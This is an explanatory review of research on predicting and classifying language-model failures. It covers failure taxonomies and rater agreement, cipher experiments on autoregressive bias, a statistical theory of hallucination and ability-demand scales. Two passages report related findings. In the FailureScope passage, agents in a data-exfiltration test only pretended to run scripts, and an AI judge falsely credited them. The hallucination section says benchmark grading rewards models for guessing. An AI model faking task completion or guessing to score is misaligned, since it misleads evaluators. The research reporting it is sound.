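Named failures seem to help agents. In one experiment, the coding agent SWE-agent tried to fix 50 software faults. It fixed 50% without reviewing its work, 60% when it reviewed its work in its own words, 68% with MAST as a checklist and 70% with AdaMAST's codes. The last two results differ by a single fault, so most of the gain over free-form review came from having a checklist at all. In a larger test, a program redesigned a group of agents using feedback on their failures. The resulting designs solved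 87.9% of 655 olympiad problems after free-form feedback, 89.5% after MAST-based feedback and 91.9% after AdaMAST-based feedback. The main comparison used single runs, so luck in the search for a design may explain part of that difference.

### Failure codes in successful runs

An attempt can succeed even if it contains a failure listed in a taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues applied their failure codes to 85 attempts at 17 tasks that an agent sometimes completed and sometimes didn't. The median number of codes was four for failed attempts and three for successful ones. Choosing the attempt with the fewest codes would pick a success 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice, so the number of codes helps only a little in predicting success.

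In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a run had succeeded. The models were less accurate when they had to check the run against every code first. They found real errors and predicted failure, even though the agent had gone on to succeed.

How often a label appears among failed runs is weak evidence about what caused the failures. If 60% of failed runs contain a coordination error, but so do 50% of successful ones, fixing coordination may not help much. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure, because several causes can interact. But it covers only runs that gave a wrong answer, so its counts can't show how common the same communication problems are in runs that gave a right one.

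### How to calculate kappa

Two raters who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. The percentage of cases on which they agree can therefore be misleading, and kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had a language model and native speakers of the study's languages separately judge whether 142 wrong answers to mathematics problems showed Compositional Collapse. Beesetty had defined this as a failure in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it.

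| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 50.7%. The inspector chose "yes" for 66.2% of the answers and the people for 36.6%. If these choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose "yes" in 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of cases and "no" in 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the two, or about 45.7%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

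κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

The inspector and the people agreed hardly more often than if they had answered without looking at the same transcripts.

### A failure mode that depended on the order of the tests

Beesetty set out to measure how often Compositional Collapse occurs. Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages, giving 2,316 usable results, including 1,546 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 read each answer and quoted any evidence of Compositional Collapse, Reasoning Drift (early steps are right, but a later error spoils the rest) or Format Instability (the layout breaks). Failures with no evidence of these went into a remainder category.

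A program gave each failure one label by checking the failure modes in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked for Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common label in all twelve models.

But 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one mode, nearly always both Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this likely, because a model that notes a change in speed, calculates correctly for several steps and then forgets the change fits both. When Beesetty checked for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

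The three modes can be put in six orders. Depending on the order, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of the failures and Drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse and Drift were each the most common failure in three of the six orders. Using the same judgements, a paper that reported only one order could present Collapse as either a minor problem or the main weakness of language models.

The overlap was greatest in the weakest models. Four of the twelve models solved less than 10% of the problems and produced almost half of the failures. Without these four, the share of failures with evidence for more than one mode falls to 38.7%, which is still enough to change a ranking.

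Reporting the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse avoids this problem, because that figure doesn't depend on the order. It ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. But it still depends on the inspector's judgement, and in Beesetty's next test, people did not share that judgement.

### What people and reworded instructions changed

Native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but little more than chance would predict on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse (kappa 0.093). All four disagreements about correctness involved transcripts that had been cut short.

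People could apply the category fairly consistently, which counts against the explanation that it is too vague. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the 142 wrong answers again, without seeing the earlier labels. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups' labels had a kappa of 0.659.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received, word for word. The table shows how much difference this made.

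| Raters | Answers compared | Kappa for Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second groups of people | 121 | 0.659 |
| Inspector with original instructions, and second group | 106 | 0.147 |
| Inspector with the people's instructions, and second group | 106 | 0.636 |
| Inspector with original instructions, and with the people's | 106 | 0.197 |

The same model's labels agreed with human labels about as well as human labels agreed with each other, but only under the new instructions. Its new labels hardly agreed with its earlier ones, so most of the disagreement came from the instructions rather than from any inability to judge the transcripts.

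The original instructions differed in four ways. They counted parts of a problem that the model invented, as well as parts it identified. They asked for evidence of every failure mode, which may encourage a judge to find some, while people answered a single yes-or-no question. They gave no example, and they told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty can't tell which difference mattered most. The example may have helped the people and the reworded inspector agree by narrowing what they all counted as Collapse, so the higher kappas hold for this definition with this example.

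### Failures that came from the translations

The original inspector labelled 66.2% of the 142 answers as Collapse, 1.81 times the rate among the first group of people. Most of this excess came from one pair of closely related problems rather than from a general tendency to find too many cases. The ratio was 4.18 on that pair and fell to 1.17 when Beesetty set the pair aside.

The problems ask what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%, but a correct reading of the faulty text gives 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models got either problem right in these two languages, even those that got more than two thirds of all the problems right.

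The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample as Collapse, while the two groups of people chose that label for four and eight. Many models had correctly answered the question they were given, but the inspector compared their answers with the reference answer and marked them as missing a detail. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the text didn't mention spots.

The faulty translations explain much of why the inspector assigned too many Collapse labels, but not why it disagreed with people about individual answers. With both problems removed, kappa was still only 0.180.

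Beesetty's evidence covers one failure mode, eight basic problem types and one original set of instructions, so it doesn't show that other taxonomies are equally unreliable. Comparisons between models can still be right when agreement on individual answers is poor, because errors in both directions can cancel out. But a study that compares failure modes across models needs to show that its errors do cancel out. Checking a different order of tests takes almost no extra work, since the program can reuse its existing judgements.

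### Exact rules, uncertain labels

Replacing the judge with fixed rules would remove disagreement between raters, but it wouldn't settle which label is right. Prejzner's program sorted failures on the Polish tool-use tasks without any human or model judgement. It checked for a wrong final answer, then a format error, then misuse of tools, and labelled each failure with the first match. Prejzner rewrote the rules from their description and got identical counts.

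For one model, Llama-PLLuM-8B, the program labelled 130 of 140 failures as arithmetic errors. But 101 of the 140 met the conditions for more than one category. Most of these combined a wrong answer with misuse of tools, such as calling them in the wrong order. Reversing the order of the rules would change the labels of all 101, or 72% of the failures. The order of the rules could therefore determine whether a developer tries to improve the model's arithmetic or its use of tools.

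One mistake can also produce two signs of failure. When Bielik-Minitron-7B put a tool's name in the wrong field, the rejected message counted as a format error and the missing tool call counted as misuse of tools. In the least compressed version of this model, 18 of 21 failures had both signs. The program classified these as format errors, which was probably right because Prejzner had traced many of them to the misplaced name, but no one could tell that from the rules alone.

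Prejzner also found that a taxonomy designed around one model may suit another badly. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits makes it smaller but less accurate. All three models in the study collapsed when Prejzner went from three bits to two, but they failed in different ways. Bielik-11B, the larger model from which Bielik-Minitron was made, stopped at the first step in 37 of its 64 failures, giving an invented answer without using any tools. Bielik-Minitron's typical failure lasted four steps. Prejzner measured these differences from the length and content of the transcripts, so they don't depend on the labels.

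### Grouping questions by which models fail them

Saban's *FailureScope* provides the best evidence that a taxonomy can save work in testing. It groups questions mainly by which models get them wrong, and only slightly by what they are about. Saban started with 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and the results of 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models got wrong. The program sorted these into 25 groups, most of which contained questions from more than one benchmark.

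To test the groups, Saban excluded one model, rebuilt the taxonomy from the other 17, and used a small number of questions to estimate which groups the excluded model was worst at. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order of the groups matches the true one. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Way of choosing questions | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
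|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Spread across the taxonomy's groups | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With 50 questions, choosing them by the taxonomy showed a model's weak areas much better than choosing at random, and somewhat better than spreading them across benchmarks. With 100 questions, the taxonomy was no better than spreading them across benchmarks. With 25 questions, it ranked the models' overall accuracy less well than random choice did, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.72.

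The comparison favours the taxonomy in one respect, because the "weak areas" are the taxonomy's own groups and a method that makes sure to cover every group has an advantage at ranking them. Saban's other test avoids some of this problem by using no questions from the missing model's groups. It predicts the missing model's failures by copying those of the most similar model. Given one group that the missing model mostly fails and one that it doesn't, this method rates the failed group as riskier about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models.

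Some of the failures behind the groups may not be real. All four leading models failed the same 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. Four models guessing at random would all be wrong on only about 158 (32%). Leading models are unlikely to do worse than guessing, so a scoring fault probably explains many of these failures. The groups could still predict future scores under the same faulty scoring, but they would be a poor guide to what the models know.

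Saban did catch a fault of this kind in an experiment on agents told to send data out of a closed test system. For one type of attack, a language model acting as judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, but the system's records showed that no agent had sent anything. The agents had only described the harmful script or pretended to run it, and the judge had mistaken this for actually running it.

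The names of the groups are less reliable than the groups themselves. When two language models labeled the main failure mode of each group in an earlier version with 15 groups, their labels matched for 11, a kappa of only 0.25. In all four disagreements, GPT-5.4 labeled the group "reasoning failure" and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano labeled it "knowledge gap". The difference affects a developer who responds to "knowledge gap" by adding more facts to the training text, but not someone who uses the groups only to choose test questions.

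## Predicting failures from what a model was trained to do

A failure taxonomy can only sort mistakes that someone has already seen. To predict mistakes on an untested task, researchers need to know what makes a task hard for a language model, which may differ from what makes it hard for a person. Some have looked for the answer in how developers train the models.

### The problem a system had to solve

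Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on buried food. A biologist who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted the difference. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models and calls it the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. The models are trained on autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it.

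McCoy and colleagues argue that a system's strengths and weaknesses depend on its training task, its training examples and its design. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, text from the internet and a neural network. They left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because the next-word phase is much longer. This was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but developers have since added a great deal of training on problems with checkable answers.

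### Why likely answers should be easier

Their main example is the shift cipher, a simple code that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". The reader decodes a message by moving each letter back, and this works the same way whether or not the message makes sense.

McCoy and colleagues argue that it will make a difference to a language model. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, this means finding the output that maximises

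P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term, the likelihood, is the probability of the coded text if the output is the right message. The second, the prior, is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the coded text. Only one message can produce a given coded text, so the likelihood should be zero for every other message, and the prior should have no effect. But a model that learns the cipher from examples learns it imperfectly, so it gives some wrong messages a small likelihood, and the prior then affects the result.

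Suppose the coded sentence means "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A model might give the last word, "bjy", a likelihood of 0.9 if the answer is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". If "own" is a thousand times more common than "owl" at the end of such a sentence, the model will favour "own" by 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1. GPT-4 answered "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model faces a problem of this form, not that it performs this calculation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this approach as a computational-level analysis.

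Three predictions follow. Models should do better when the right answer is likely text. They should do better on tasks that appear often in the training text, because more examples help them estimate the likelihood. They should sometimes do better when the input is likely text, but this effect should be weaker, because models can often handle inputs they have never seen. McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks are harder than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

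### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a less likely version of each by swapping some words for unexpected ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words of that version to make a very unlikely one. They encoded the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

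The mistakes also tended toward probable text, as predicted. In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each original sentence to a similar but implausible word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the plausible word more often than the correct one, for example writing "others" instead of "otters". When the cipher shifted letters by ten places, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, one of its answers was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". On this argument, we would expect such an answer from a model that has barely learned the cipher, because its output then depends almost entirely on the prior, and famous quotations have a high prior.

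Next, they compared common tasks with rare ones that need the same steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages in which each letter was shifted one place along the alphabet and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People often use a shift of one to explain the cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

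The table gives GPT-4's results on some other pairs.

| First version | Second version | Correct on first | Correct on second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | Sort numbers in descending order | 82% | 80% |

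The first sum converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often on the web, while the second has no special use. The sorting results are the most convincing, because they include a control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 didn't have the same trouble with descending numbers, which suggests that sorting backwards isn't hard in itself.

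The likelihood of the input usually mattered little, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones. Input probability made no significant difference when it reversed sentences or formed acronyms. The exception was giving public figures' birthdays, where GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most in web text and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. No rule connects a name to a birthday, so a model can learn the date only from its training data.

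The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Models did better when the correct output was likely in almost every case, except that Claude 3 formed unlikely acronyms about as well as likely ones and Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers at all. Claude 3 also did well on some rare cipher shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method of decoding than the other models.

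### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because OpenAI had trained it to reason through problems as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 47% on the least likely messages and 92% on the most likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but its gap between the two was slightly wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. As a ratio, the effect looks smaller for o1, which was about twice as accurate on the most likely messages as on the least likely, while GPT-4 was about four times as accurate.

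The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more clearly. On the original versions of five pairs of tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and the rare task. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of the pairs harder. o1 was then better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order, and better at decoding unlikely messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

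The number of tokens that o1 used for its hidden reasoning was another measure of difficulty. The model formed first-letter acronyms correctly 100% of the time and second-letter acronyms 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one. On the other three pairs, it used almost the same number for both versions.

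Later papers provide less direct evidence because their main aims were different. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode two nonsense strings with a shift of three. It decoded the second correctly as "zlmqwe" but turned the first, which should have been "rakibo", into the real word "ranker", even though its written reasoning was correct. In *CipherBank* (2025), wrongly decoded names were the largest category in one breakdown of errors on messages with a shift of 13, at 38%. The theory could explain this, since names are hard to guess from context, but other explanations are possible.

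*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method of writing better instructions for models, including early reasoning models such as o3-mini. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, which suggests that the uncommon ones had more room for improvement. But GPT-4o often did badly with a shift of ten specifically because it mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet. These results don't show how strong the effect is in the best models of late 2026. A model that can run a program could avoid the problem by writing a short decoder, which would move "owl" and "own" back by 13 places equally well.

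### What would have counted against the theory

Predictions that a model will find one version of a task harder than another are difficult to refute. McCoy and colleagues point out that perfect scores on both versions wouldn't count against their predictions, which is fair, since a model that makes no mistakes can't show which version is harder. But they also say that any setting with the predicted difference supports their claims, even if other settings show no difference. That standard is too lenient, because someone who tried enough settings would find a few such differences by chance.

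A stricter test would use tasks on which a model makes mistakes, keep the steps the same and vary only how common the task or answer is. The results would count against the theory if accuracy didn't follow frequency, or if the mistakes tended towards less likely text. Several of the experiments could have produced such results. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in web text (a correlation of 0.84) than to the length of the list (0.70), which one might expect to matter most.

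Other results can only be explained after the fact. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, but outsiders can't check this. The prediction about inputs is only that likely ones "sometimes" help, so it could still hold despite two counting experiments in which the less likely inputs gave slightly better results.

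The o1 results raise a similar difficulty. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's success on rare tasks to its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability to its training on text. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory didn't predict how much each kind of training would matter, so a much larger or smaller effect would also have been compatible with it.

### Why true training text can lead to false answers

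When a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, it often gives a date anyway. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary statistics predicts such hallucinations.

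They begin with a base model, which has had only its first training on text, and assume that this text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text and half are random falsehoods. The test-taker has to say whether each item is valid. Any language model can take this test: an item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

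rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of truths ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof covers the two ways a model can get an item wrong. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. If the model rejects a truth, some of what appears in real text lies below the threshold. A well-calibrated model must put the same amount of probability below the threshold, and most of that goes to falsehoods because they vastly outnumber truths there. The factor of two appears because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the test. If the last two terms are small, a model that gets 10% of the test wrong will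 produce falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

Models rarely misspell words but often invent dates because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas nothing about a wrong birthday distinguishes it from the right one. Models can also make errors when a pattern exists but they are poorly suited to it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But both Claude models in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* counted letters correctly in all 500 of their runs with reasoning switched off, so written reasoning isn't the only remedy.

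### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text alone, using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all, and a base model that answers them has to guess.

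The once-seen facts are only a measure of what is missing. The theory doesn't say that the model will get those particular facts wrong.

The full result includes corrections. If *s* is the share of training examples that are the only ones about their subject, *N* is the number of examples and *F* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*F* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

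For birthdays, *F* is 364, so the first correction is about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million training examples, the second is about 1.5 points. If *s* is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the second correction grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The rule of thumb that a model will be wrong at least 20% of the time if it saw 20% of facts only once is therefore exact only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to *s*, so the minimum can't be much higher.

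A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated, because that answer is rare in real text. Next-word training pushes models towards good calibration. If a model could match the text better by raising or lowering the probability of every response above a certain probability threshold, further training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but this makes it less well calibrated.

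### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even though later training can reduce them, because of the way people grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

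"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points for answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 90%, so a model that is less sure than that scores better on average by admitting ignorance. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

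This kind of grading certainly rewards guessing, but it is less certain that the grading is why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues support the second claim with the argument about scores and their survey of benchmarks, but they don't report an experiment in which changing the grading reduced hallucinations. A developer can also reward honesty in training while the public benchmarks stay the same, so the benchmarks' effect depends on how much developers care about their scores.

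### Objections and later tests

The estimate from once-seen facts assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of most knowledge. For example, someone who has never read about a particular French novelist can still guess which language she writes in. The theory also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but expect even more errors when users ask other kinds. They also classify every response as right, wrong or "I don't know", so a biography with one wrong date counts as just as wrong as one that is entirely made up.

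*Innovation* (2026) points out a deeper limitation in an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. In that version, a statement counts as a fact only if it could come from the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said anything that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true.

The first tests of the earlier version supported its main prediction. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, reports controlled simulations in which the hallucination rate rose from about zero, roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less well calibrated and its hallucination rate fell, in some cases by half. The theory allows for this because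 the minimum error rate it predicts falls as calibration gets worse.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study new statements that turn out to be true. The 2024 theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Almost all of them are false, so the theory predicts practically no discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the training text makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every falsehood.

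Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small open models to name a material from its properties. They varied how many training examples involved a combination of chemical elements that appeared only once, but kept the total number of examples the same. They counted a discovery when a model gave the exact formula of a material that entered a public database after the training data ended. Models made more discoveries when their training set contained more once-seen combinations, even when every training set covered the same number of combinations, so greater variety can't explain the result. When the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the original database, both its correct and its incorrect new formulas increased.

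Training on the same data three or five times made calibration worse in the sets where many combinations appeared only once, and the link with discovery disappeared. These results come from models far smaller than the best current ones, but they suggest that removing rare facts from training data to prevent hallucinations could also make a model less useful for research.

### Choosing cases before anyone has tried them

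McCoy and colleagues had a reason to test GPT-4 on acronyms made from second letters, because the task is rare even though its steps are easy. A tester wouldn't have got that idea from a list of GPT-4's failures in early 2023, even if the list included a badly decoded cipher. McCoy and colleagues also had a reason to test shuffled sentences. They note that a benchmark made from ordinary text would contain few improbable sentences, so a model could get a good score for decoding even if it decodes improbable sentences badly. By the same reasoning, a tester today would check whether a model correctly copies an odd surname that is one letter away from a common one.

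A developer can use the hallucination theory to predict how often a calibrated base model will be wrong before anyone asks it a question, by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies seldom publish their training text. The prediction covers only the overall error rate, not which birthdays the model will get wrong or how often the finished chatbot will guess.

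McCoy and colleagues predict which of two tasks is harder, but not by how much, so a company can't use their theory to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job. Neither theory identifies what happens inside the network when it produces a wrong answer, and neither explains much about failures that depend on the length of a task. The Tower of Hanoi is a common example in programming courses and has the same rules with eight discs as with three, but the reasoning models of early 2025 could solve only the smaller versions.

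## Predicting failures from the demands and length of a task

Some researchers start from the task to predict failures that a model's training doesn't explain. One approach is to rate how much of each ability a question requires and compare the ratings with what the model can do. Another is to count the steps in a task, or the minutes a person would need for it, and calculate how likely the model is to finish without a mistake.

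### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and "mind modelling", which includes theory of mind. Five cover knowledge of the natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences (such as mathematics), social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. The last two are atypicality, or how unusual the question is, and volume, which depends on how long a fully competent person would need to complete it.

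Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. A guide describes every level and gives three example questions for each. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are D" might get level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. A story in which Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, so that Sally looks for it in the wrong place, might get level 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

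Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, drawn from 20 existing benchmarks. These questions make up the ADeLe battery, named after "annotated demand levels". Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs, so the model and the people mostly put the questions in the same order of difficulty.

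It is less clear what the levels themselves mean. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the rule of thumb behind them. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed at a question, its level *L* is roughly

*L* = log_*B*(√*B* / *p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of ten, about 32% of people would succeed at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.03% at level 4. But most adults understand the story about Sally and Anne, so level 4 can't be right for it on this rule. Even with a base of two, only 9% of people would succeed at level 4. The 2026 paper proposes to set the levels from estimates of how many people in the world would answer each question correctly, which should remove mismatches of this kind.

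### From ratings to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a curve, and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it has about an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level and a better chance on easier ones.

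An ability level has an advantage over an ordinary test score because it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40% without making it any worse at science. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the prediction rule with an imaginary model that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales.

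| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Ability high enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 4 | No |
| Third | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The rule predicts that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. It also predicts that the model would probably succeed if someone rewrote the question to demand only level 1 on the second scale.

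For their main results, however, Zhou and colleagues used a more complicated method than this comparison. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The results therefore show that the ratings contain useful information, but they don't directly test the simpler comparison.

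### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. They compared their predictor with two "black boxes", which predict from the text of a question and give no reasons that people can read. One was a random forest that used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small language model they fine-tuned to predict success.

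The table shows each predictor's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates successes from failures. The AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

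| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned language model. On new tasks it did slightly better, and its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

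The hardest test was to predict results on whole benchmarks that the predictor had never seen. The AUROC of the predictor based on demand ratings fell to 0.75, which means that when given one success and one failure, it rated the failure as more likely to succeed about one time in four. It still did much better than the black-box predictors, but the result is modest for a company that wants to know whether a model can do a new kind of work.

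The drop was largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so evaluators would need harder questions to measure their abilities.

### The claim to have settled the reasoning debate

In the ability profiles, larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and mind modelling, although only about 300 questions tested mind modelling.

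Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the version of the study *Nature* published in April 2026 resolves the long-running debate over whether AI can reason. The school says that models can reason, but only up to a point, and that people reached contradictory conclusions because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

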